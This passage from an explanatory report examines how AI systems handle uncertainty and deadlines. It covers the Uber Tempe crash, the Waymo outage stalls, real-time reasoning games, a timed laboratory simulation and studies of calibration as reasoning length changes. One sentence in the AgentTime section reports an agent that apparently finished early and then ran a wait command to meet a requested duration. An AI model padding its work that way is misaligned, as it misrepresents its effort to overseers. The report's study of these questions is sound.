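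Hathidara then repeated the training in TextWorld, a set of text adventures. On tasks that allowed a before-and-after comparison, within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07. But the trained agent's average was still 0.506, close to guessing, and some of the gain may have come from the agent stating its confidence in a usable form more often. On live runs of WebShop, the shopping task, fewer than 2 percent of attempts succeeded. Only two or three tasks had both a success and a failure, too few to measure within-task AUROC.

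The agent trained again in TextWorld before the test, so the result shows only that the training method can be used in a second environment. Hathidara calls this transfer, but the experiments don't show whether an agent that learned to predict failure in household tasks could do so in a game it had never trained on.

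## Driverless cars in situations they were not prepared for

Traffic keeps moving while a car's software decides what to do, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 game does not advance until the system makes its next move. At 44 miles per hour, a car covers about 20 metres every second. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman its software had been tracking for 5.6 seconds. In December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in San Francisco during a power failure, some of them while waiting for a person to confirm that they could cross an intersection.

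Neither event provides a calibration curve, which plots accuracy at each level of confidence. The official timeline of the Tempe crash lists labels, predicted paths and speeds but no probabilities, and Waymo's accounts of the power failure don't give its cars' confidence at the dark signals. Both events can still show how a system's response to doubt may go wrong.

### Tempe: a label that kept changing

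The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed a crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. At about 10 p.m., a woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

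The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, it assigned a "vehicle" in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

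| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
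| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software relabeled her, it discarded the evidence of that movement. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's measured speed, and only if the label stayed the same.

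Uber knew about this kind of situation, although its software was not prepared for it. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had encountered people crossing between intersections, and operator training covered such encounters.

The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, like a language model's conflicting answers to a repeated question, but Uber's software based each prediction on the latest label. It could have considered several paths the object might take and slowed the car in case one of them crossed the car's lane.

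The label had already changed twice by 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 metres from the point of collision. If the car had begun braking gently then, at 2 m/s², it would have reached that point only a second later, at about 23 mph, and would have had time to brake harder once the danger was clear.

### The last 1.2 seconds

When the software finally predicted a collision, avoiding it required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software therefore began "action suppression", a one-second pause in which it held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added the pause because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Unnecessary hard braking is also risky. Other vehicles had hit Uber's test cars from behind 25 times in the previous 18 months, though the NTSB doesn't attribute those collisions to false alarms.

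The pause used up five sixths of the remaining time. When the pause ended, the car was still on course to hit the woman, and Uber had designed it not to brake at maximum force if that would only make a crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

Removing the pause alone would not have prevented the collision. Uber also kept braking from building up faster than 5 m/s² per second, so reaching the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² took 1.4 seconds, longer than the car had left. Braking immediately within these limits would have slowed the car from 43 to about 35 mph by impact. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have cut the impact speed to about 27 mph.

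The car lost more time to the earlier mistakes in predicting her path than to the pause. Within Uber's original limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop. It was still about 48 metres from her 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software, which had classified her as a bicycle, predicted that she would continue along the next lane.

Uber's main fallback was the operator, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

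The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had disabled it, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

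After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for people crossing between intersections. It also removed the pause and let the car brake hard to soften a collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it had lowered its maximum testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, so the result may not hold at higher speeds.

### San Francisco: too many questions at once

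On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared its cars for dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes request a "confirmation check" first. Insurance Journal (2025) describes the "fleet response" agents who answer the cars' queries remotely.

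Waymo (2026) reported in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic signals were out by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. It also reported that at about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to agents began to far exceed their usual number, and agents took longer to reply. Some cars stayed at intersections because Waymo had designed them to wait for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

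When cars request help faster than human agents can answer, a backlog builds quickly. Suppose agents can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, most get a prompt reply. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one to ask must wait 15 minutes. Asking a person works well when cars need help at different times, but a power failure causes many cars to need the same help at once.

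The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, apparently most of those they reached. Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to move the rest manually. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total doesn't show how often cars were waiting for confirmation.

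The stalled cars also got in other people's way. Some blocked other robotaxis, which may be hard to sort out if remote staff handle each car separately, according to Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. Waymo said it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves. Officials at a city hearing showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

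### When a question is worth the wait

Whether a car should ask depends on its confidence and on how long the answer will take. Let p be its confidence that it can cross safely, L the harm of a wrong crossing, c the harm of blocking the road for one second, and w the expected wait in seconds. If the agent's answer is always right, asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,L > c\,w$$

Suppose a wrong crossing does as much harm as blocking the road for 10,000 seconds. If confirmation takes 10 seconds, the car should ask for it when its chance of being wrong is above 0.1 percent. If confirmation takes 15 minutes, the car should ask only when that chance is above 9 percent. A car that is 98 percent confident should therefore ask on an ordinary day but cross during a long backlog, provided its confidence is accurate. Waymo acknowledged that it had set its confirmation rules during early deployment and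 was adapting them to a larger fleet.

Waymo made two main changes. A sudden rise in the number of questions cars send about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as having a power failure. At the hearing Wang covered, Waymo's director of product management said that cars in a marked region don't need to send those questions.

Knowing about a power failure in the city can justify much higher confidence that a traffic signal is dead, even without better cameras. For example, a car that sees no lit lamp might be 80 percent sure that the signal is dead rather than working but hidden from its cameras, which is odds of 4 to 1. If a power failure makes dead signals 100 times as common relative to hidden ones, the odds rise to 400 to 1, or about 99.8 percent.

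People who assist driverless cars remotely can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

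### When stopping is not always safe

Uber's software kept driving despite repeated signs that it hadn't identified what was ahead, while Waymo's cars waited for confirmation even when waiting blocked traffic. Both designs relied on a person to resolve the uncertainty, but neither ensured that the person could respond in time. Uber's operator was looking away, and Waymo's agents had a backlog.

The right fallback differs between these events. In Tempe, the car could have slowed down while the label was uncertain, then braked as hard as possible once a collision was likely, even if it was too late to avoid one. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked before hitting a child. The NTSB reports that the child had minor injuries. The Tempe car was travelling much faster, so the outcomes aren't directly comparable.

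In San Francisco, stopping was a reasonable fallback for one car for a few seconds, but not for many cars over several minutes. A car that has already entered an intersection may be safer clearing it than stopping there. If its confidence is still low, it could then pull over out of traffic before the next crossing. Waymo eventually told its whole fleet to pull over, but a car with a time limit on waiting for an answer could do so sooner.

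A later recall involved a similar choice. In May 2026, Waymo told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a potentially impassable flooded lane (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Slowing gives a car more time to assess the water but doesn't help if the car then drives in, and stopping suddenly on a fast road is also dangerous. Until it had a permanent fix, Waymo relied partly on keeping cars away from such roads by tightening its weather restrictions and updating its maps.

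Another recall concerned cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars may have failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Lower confidence might help with the first problem, but the second can occur even when a car recognises the zone, because the mistake is in how it weighs one danger against another.

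Dark intersections can present a different problem, because police may direct traffic by hand, as they did in San Francisco. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall to improve how its cars respond to such directions. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had followed the directions of an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. The report does not link the collision to the changes Waymo made after the power failure. But a car that no longer requests help with dark signals must still detect an officer and may need help interpreting the officer's directions.

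Software updates don't always solve these problems. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some stopped for school buses and then moved off too early. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 the regulator began reviewing whether that fix had worked, since most of the violations it was examining came after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

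Waymo issued a second recall that November because its cars could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. California had already barred them from its freeways after several entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States while it worked on a fix.

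## Games and laboratory tasks that do not wait for the model

Researchers can run the same game situation at different speeds to see how much better a decision would have been with more time to think, which a crash report can't show about a car's decision. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* with Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three games that keep moving while a language model reasons. In Freeway the model crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it makes soup with a scripted partner.

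Each game moves on one step whenever the model has generated a fixed number of tokens, from 32,000 at the slowest setting to 4,000 at the fastest. If the model hasn't chosen a move by then, the software makes a default move, which is to keep going in the same direction in Freeway and Snake or to stand still in Overcooked. Counting tokens instead of seconds keeps the results independent of the hardware. On DeepSeek's own service, 4,000 tokens took about three minutes and 32,000 took about 25, so even the fastest setting is very slow by human standards.

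### Slow plans and hasty moves

Wen and colleagues compared three agent designs. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers without long reasoning, to choose a move at every step. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which reasoned until it finished and then played out a series of moves. AgileThinker ran both models at once. R1 reasoned continuously, and near the end of each step V3 chose a move based on R1's unfinished reasoning and the current state of the game.

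The table shows scores at medium difficulty, averaged over the three games, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tokens per step | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Planning | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| AgileThinker | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The reactive agent's score did not change with speed, but it fell as the games got harder. At 8,000 tokens a step, it fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

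The planning agent could fail even when its reasoning was sound. In one Snake game, the nearest food lay in a trap. The reactive agent went for it and crashed three steps later. The planning agent recognised the trap, but at step 3 it was still reasoning about the position at step 1. The snake had kept moving by default, and the outdated plan steered it into a wall. AgileThinker's fast model had both R1's warning about the trap and the snake's current position, and it turned towards safer food.

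When a plan becomes outdated, the agent's confidence in it does too. Suppose a plan is 95 percent likely to work from the position the agent analysed, and each step that passes has a 10 percent chance of making it useless. If the agent finishes reasoning five steps later, the plan is only about 56 percent likely to work. An agent that still reports 95 percent is overconfident about the present position, even though that estimate was correct for the position it analysed.

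Cutting the reasoning short didn't solve the problem. When Wen and colleagues stopped R1 at 4,000 tokens and made it answer, it averaged a score of about 0.01, because the interrupted reasoning seldom led to a usable move. They also had R1 write a program to choose moves instantly. This worked fairly well in Freeway, where a program can search every possible path, but less well in the other games. One program for Snake looked only five moves ahead.

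The planning agent beat AgileThinker in Snake at the slowest speed (0.96 to 0.83), and the reactive agent beat it in easy Snake games. AgileThinker still had an advantage when the test ran in real time, with one step every six minutes. The main tests used only DeepSeek models, because AgileThinker needs access to the model's reasoning, which most commercial developers hide.

Nobody asked these agents how likely their moves were to succeed, so the scores show how much a time limit lowers performance but not whether the model's confidence reflects that loss. Research on timed decisions seldom measures confidence, and the studies that do usually limit tokens on a problem that does not change while the model works.

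### Training under the clock

Most developers train agents in environments that pause while the agents think, which may explain why the agents do badly when the environment keeps changing. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of Snake and Frogger, another game about crossing traffic. They tested it with only 50 to 400 tokens per step, far fewer than Wen and colleagues had allowed.

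They made three changes to the usual training. The game kept moving while the model reasoned. The software added each new game state to the model's context immediately, even mid-reasoning, so that the model could revise a plan before acting on it. Training also began at a slow pace of 1,600 tokens per step and gradually sped up. The table shows the share of the available reward that the model earned in Snake as these changes were added one at a time.

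| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | Familiar tasks, 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| New states appear during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Speed rises gradually | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

On the new task at the highest speed, most of the gain came from practice in a moving game. Seeing new states in time to revise a plan directly addresses staleness. It helped more at 200 tokens than at 50, probably because 50 tokens leave little room for revision.

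Schneider and colleagues also counted how games ended in Frogger, which the models had not trained on. At 50 tokens per step, the model trained in a game that waited for its moves lost every time because a car hit it while it was still reasoning. A model trained with a strict limit on its reasoning always moved in time but lost 76 percent of its games through wrong moves. The model trained with all three changes won 69 percent, lost 19 percent through inaction and lost 12 percent through wrong moves. At 400 tokens per step, the model trained with the strict limit won 97 percent of its games, and the model trained with all three changes won 95 percent.

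The trained model appears to have learned when thinking longer is worth the delay. This skill must draw on some estimate of how good its current move is, but the model never outputs that estimate, so we can't tell from its wins whether it is calibrated. The results also come from one small model in simple games. The training method gradually speeds up the environment, so it can't be used on real roads or in real laboratories, where the trainer doesn't control the speed.

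### A laboratory decision with a deadline

Automated laboratories have strict time limits too. In one, a reaction must stop after 35 seconds. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) simulates such a laboratory to measure how much extra reasoning helps when an answer can arrive too late. A language model reads noisy measurements of a sample, either optical fibre or tiny semiconductor particles, and accepts or rejects it. If the answer is late, the laboratory rejects the sample.

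Accepting a good sample earns 1, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns nothing. Every choice also carries a tiny penalty for removing the sample. If p is the probability that the sample is good, accepting has an expected value of 2p − 1 before the penalty, so it is the right choice when p is above one half. The researchers wrote the rules that generate the samples and the noise, so they could calculate p exactly. They scored each answer by its regret, the difference in expected value between the best action and the model's action.

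Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 has a fast mode that answers directly and a thinking mode that may reason first. With no deadline, thinking cut the average regret from 0.268 to 0.057 on 1,200 samples. Most of fast mode's regret, 0.189, came from asking for more work on a sample that it should have accepted. The prompt gave the cutoff and the duration of each action, but the model had to work out that nothing more would fit. Much of the benefit of thinking therefore came from noticing that time had run out. Raising the thinking effort further brought no detectable improvement.

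The deadline tests removed the option of more work. With 60 seconds allowed, the model earned 0.123 more per sample in thinking mode than in fast mode. With 2.1 seconds, the advantage was 0.005, and only 55 percent of answers in thinking mode arrived in time, compared with 99 percent in fast mode. For one sample that was almost certainly good, the model wrongly chose to reject in fast mode. In thinking mode it chose to accept but took 3.7 seconds, so the laboratory rejected the sample.

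### Why late answers can be worth more

Multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer correctly estimates the value of a slow mode only if late and on-time answers are equally valuable. Barazandeh and colleagues give an example in which answers gain 0.2 over the fallback on average and half arrive on time, so the predicted gain is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. If the model is slowest on the samples where it helps most, on-time answers might gain 0.05 and late ones 0.35. The average is still 0.2, but the laboratory uses only the on-time half, so the actual gain is 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025.

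The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let T be 1 for an on-time answer and 0 for a late one, and let v be the answer's gain over the fallback. If every answer is usable, the prediction multiplies two averages, while the delivered gain is the average of the product. The difference between them is the covariance of T and v with its sign reversed:

$$\mathbb{E}[T]\,\mathbb{E}[v]-\mathbb{E}[Tv]=-\operatorname{Cov}(T,v)$$

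Now let t be the share of answers on time. The average gain is t × v_on + (1 − t) × v_late, and the delivered gain is t × v_on. Subtracting the delivered gain from the prediction gives

$$t\,\bigl[t\,v_{\text{on}}+(1-t)\,v_{\text{late}}\bigr]-t\,v_{\text{on}}=t(1-t)\,(v_{\text{late}}-v_{\text{on}})$$

In the example, the error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.075, which is the gap between 0.1 and 0.025. The error is zero when all answers arrive on time or none do. If some of the model's answers are unusable, the formula applies only to the usable ones, and the result is multiplied by their share of all answers.

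The same problem affects confidence. An agent needs to estimate the chance that an answer will be both right and on time, and it can't get that by multiplying two separately calibrated numbers. For example, multiplying a 90 percent chance of being right by a 70 percent chance of being on time gives 63 percent. But the agent will succeed 60 percent of the time if all its wrong answers are on time, and 70 percent if they are all late.

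To measure the error in practice, Barazandeh and colleagues collected one answer per mode for 1,200 new samples, then applied different deadlines to the recorded arrival times. With a 2.1-second deadline, on-time thinking answers gained 0.051 on average, while late ones gained 0.251. Of the on-time answers, 96 percent had used no thinking tokens. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens gained 0.53 on average, but all of them were late.

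With all samples pooled, 45 percent of thinking-mode answers were on time. The simple multiplication predicted a gain of 0.073, but the laboratory received 0.023. Part of that error arises because some kinds of sample are both slower to judge and more valuable to get right, so Barazandeh and colleagues repeated the calculation within groups of similar samples. The prediction fell to 0.047, still twice the actual gain. For fast mode, the predicted and actual gains were both 0.048. A laboratory relying on these predictions would have thought the two modes about equal, when the gain from fast mode was twice as large.

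A repeat with 300 new samples again found that late answers were worth more and that the multiplication overstated the value of thinking. This time thinking delivered slightly more than fast mode, but the interval for the difference included zero, so the experiments don't settle which mode is better at 2.1 seconds. When the researchers rescored the answers with a different fallback, in which the laboratory accepted a sample whenever an answer was late, the multiplication understated the advantage of thinking at 4 and 6 seconds.

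### Other models and a busy server

The evidence for Claude Sonnet 5.5 is weaker. Thinking lowered its regret from 0.062 to 0.047, and the advantage of thinking over fast mode grew by 0.015 between 2.1 and 60 seconds, but neither difference was statistically significant. Sonnet's fast mode already did about as well as Haiku's thinking mode did on other samples, so thinking may have had little left to improve.

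In a later comparison with equal numbers of easy, intermediate and hard decisions, the deadline hurt stronger models more. When every answer counted, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 0.454 per decision, out of a maximum of 0.476. When only answers given within 2.1 seconds counted, it gained 0.047, while Sonnet in fast mode gained 0.284. Opus took a median of 2.8 seconds on easy decisions and 7.8 on hard ones. Even a model that handles hard decisions well can therefore do badly under a deadline, because it takes longest on those.

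How long an answer takes also depends on what else the computer is doing. Barazandeh and colleagues ran an open model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of answers produced in thinking mode that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79 to 1.4 percent, though the processor's total output tripled. Because of this distribution shift in speed, an agent that had learned how often it finishes in time on a quiet server would be badly overconfident on a busy one, even if the decisions were familiar.

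One remedy is to request a fast answer and a thinking answer at the same time and use the thinking one if it arrives in time. On recorded answers, this did slightly better than the better single mode at each deadline, by an average of 0.008 per sample, but cost 78 percent more than thinking alone. A live test was inconclusive.

These experiments would suit a direct test of calibration because the exact probability that each sample is good is known, but Barazandeh and colleagues recorded only the decisions.

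### Whether models can keep track of time

A model can't allow for a deadline unless it can estimate how much time has passed. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. The agents were told this rule but had no clock.

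Agents running GPT-5.1-chat-latest, then the model behind ChatGPT, reached a deal in 4 percent of negotiations when they saw the time limit only at the start, and in 32 percent when each message also showed the seconds remaining. Their offers were about equally generous in both cases, but they accepted offers far more often when they could see the time remaining. The agents were able to negotiate, since they reached a deal 98 to 100 percent of the time when the limit was on the number of messages instead.

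Knowing the exact time isn't the whole explanation. A repeated note that the deadline was approaching, with no number in it, led to more deals than the countdown did. Telling the agents to work out the elapsed time before each message helped some models and not others:

| Negotiations ending in a deal (%) | Limit stated once | Told to track time | Remaining time shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 56 | 70 |
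| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2 | 36 | 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16 | 14 | 35 |

Showing the remaining time brought a statistically significant improvement in five of the ten models and settings in the main experiment. Some of the others hardly ever reached a deal, so their results provide little evidence about awareness of time. Sehgal and colleagues didn't test people, who might also do badly without a clock.

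Access to a clock doesn't guarantee that a model will finish in time. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a timer and three quarters of the time they normally took on each problem. On AIME competition math problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer every time and GPT-5.1 checked it on 40 percent of problems, but both finished only 33 percent in time. The Qwen3 models wrote only slightly more reasoning when they had more time.

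Ma and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for right answers that arrived in time, plus a bonus for using more of the time available. It finished 53 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 30 percent for the original model. The percentages match a set of 30 problems, which would mean the original model finished 9 and got 8 right, while the trained one finished 16 and got 10 right, so most of the additional answers were wrong. If the trained model were as confident in its finished answers as the original was, it would be overconfident on these problems. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the share of on-time answers that were right rose slightly.

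Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, came closer to testing self-knowledge. They asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed the agents on the same tasks with no time limit. The tasks ranged from science questions to long programming projects.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast (minutes) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
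| Median actual time (minutes) | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Typical error, as a factor | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

These agents mostly overestimated how long their own work would take, whereas people tend to underestimate it. The agents' estimates were much better after they finished a task, apparently because they could read timestamps and other clues in the record of their work. With those clues, Sol's estimates were typically off by 7 percent. Without them, Sol's were off by a factor of more than five, and Fable's and Astra's by a factor of about 2.6.

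Predicting a duration is also a different skill from keeping to one. When the instructions said how long to work, Astra ended 63 percent of its runs within 5 percent of the requested time, compared with 4 percent for Fable. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify from the record, Astra seemed to finish early and then ran a command to wait.

Forecasts that are too high would make an agent give up too easily. If Sol predicts 15 minutes for a job that takes it 6, and the deadline is in 10, it will leave the job to the fallback even though it could have finished in time. A forecast in minutes also doesn't show how uncertain it is. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could instead have asked each agent for the probability that it would finish within 10 minutes, and compared those probabilities with how often it did.

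## Confidence when a model reasons for less or more time

A reasoning model may write anywhere from a few dozen to tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. Unlike the timed games, some problems stay the same while the model reasons, so researchers can stop it at different points and compare its answers and confidence. Confidence usually becomes more informative as a model reasons about hard mathematics, but on questions about obscure facts, longer reasoning often leads it to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

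### Shortening and lengthening the reasoning

With open models, researchers can use a method called budget forcing to enforce an exact number of reasoning tokens. If the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning too early, software replaces the marker with the word "Wait", which makes the model continue. When the budget runs out, the software inserts the marker itself and the model has to answer.

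Commercial models usually have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, or a suggested number of thinking tokens. Both only partly determine when the model stops reasoning. A researcher can also ask for a specific number of steps in the prompt, such as three or fifteen.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence at each stopping point from the probabilities of its answer's tokens or from a percentage that it states. Some researchers instead allow the model to reply "I don't know". This gives less information, because an answer only suggests that the model's confidence was above some unknown threshold.

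### More confident right answers in mathematics

In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition. They used budget forcing to stop the models at budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. Every answer was a three-digit number, so they could compare the models' probabilities without correcting for length. They accepted an answer only if its probability exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

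With no confidence threshold, accuracy rose with the reasoning budget. R1's average confidence in its correct answers also rose, even though it answered more problems correctly. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, the models answered few or no problems with small budgets and more with large ones, but their accuracy on the problems they answered sometimes fell as the budget grew.

Accuracy among answered problems can fall when a model reasons for longer, even if its reasoning hasn't got worse. Suppose a model answers only when it is confident. With a small reasoning budget, it answers 4 of 30 problems and gets all 4 right. With a larger budget, it answers 20 and gets 17 right. Its accuracy on answered problems drops from 100 to 85 percent, although it solves 13 more problems.

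Whether the larger budget is better depends on the cost of mistakes. Jurayj and colleagues consider three penalties for a wrong answer: none, one point and 20 points. A right answer earns one point, and declining earns nothing. In the example, the total scores would be:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 17 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 20 | 4 | −43 |

With a penalty of 20 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 20/21, or about 95 percent. A calibrated model that answers only above that threshold can't lose points on average, whatever its reasoning budget. The model in the example loses points because it is overconfident. Only 85 percent of the answers in which it had at least 95 percent confidence were right.

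In the experiment, with a penalty of one point, both models scored much better with the 0.95 threshold than when they answered every problem. With the threshold, R1 also scored well above s1 at large budgets, although the two were about equally accurate when they answered everything. R1's confidence was therefore more useful for deciding when to decline. The exact size of these differences is uncertain because there were only 30 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by more than 3 points.

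### Stated confidence needs some reasoning first

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked the same R1 model to state its confidence as a percentage on 270 questions, nearly all of them about facts or mathematics. When the model had to answer immediately, its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80.

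The improvement didn't depend on finding more right answers. This table compares immediate answers with answers after about 220 tokens:

| | Accuracy, immediate | Accuracy, after reasoning | AUROC, immediate | AUROC, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 51% | 53% | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | 27% | 56% | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Podolak and Verma think that a model writes out alternative answers as it reasons, and that its stated confidence mostly reflects how many there are. To test this, they gave R1's reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o mini, and had it predict R1's answer. When GPT-4o mini read about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, its uncertainty identified R1's mistakes almost as well as R1's own stated confidence did (AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851).

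Their conclusion that R1 has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty to report goes further than the evidence, because the network could contain useful information that isn't reflected in its stated confidence. Kadavath and colleagues' trained predictor did well on trivia without any written reasoning, though it used a different model.

R1 also remained overconfident. After a few hundred tokens of reasoning, it was about 95 percent confident in its right answers and 80 percent confident in its wrong ones. Its average confidence was therefore about 89 percent, 26 points above its accuracy of 63 percent. Without reasoning, the gap must have been at least 45 points, because accuracy was 41 percent and confidence in wrong answers was even higher. Reasoning brought R1's confidence closer to its accuracy and made that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

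### Climate statements and the opinion of experts

The best-known evidence that reasoning harms calibration comes from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), which measures how well language models identify scientists' confidence in a statement, not how well the models' confidence tracks their own accuracy. The study used 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists label many of their findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid the labels and asked the models to supply them.

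The researchers converted the labels to scores from 0 to 3 and compared averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average was 6 percent too high without reasoning and 21.3 percent too high with a budget of 384 reasoning tokens. On a second set, in which scientists had rated the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer, its overestimate rose from 15.6 to 35.6 percent within 320 tokens.

The model's labels were judged against the experts' confidence. If the experts had medium confidence in a statement and the model chose "very high", the model counted as overconfident even if the statement was true. Nobody asked the model how sure it was of the label it chose. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini increasingly overstated the strength of scientific evidence, but not that it became more overconfident about its own answers. Overstating evidence is still a fault in a system that answers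 questions about health or climate.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help the model choose the right label either. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7 percent to 45 percent with small budgets, fell to 35.7 percent at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7 percent at the maximum of 24,576. The early rise was only ten statements, so it could be chance.

Search made a much larger difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 48.7 percent of the statements correctly from memory and 89.3 percent when it could search the web. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the climate reports are public and print each label right after its statement, so the model may sometimes have found the label instead of weighing the evidence.

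### From "I don't know" to a wrong answer

Questions with a definite factual answer give a more direct test. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models questions to answer from memory. They told most of the models to reply "I don't know" unless they were sure. They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which had declined more than 80 percent of the questions when given it.

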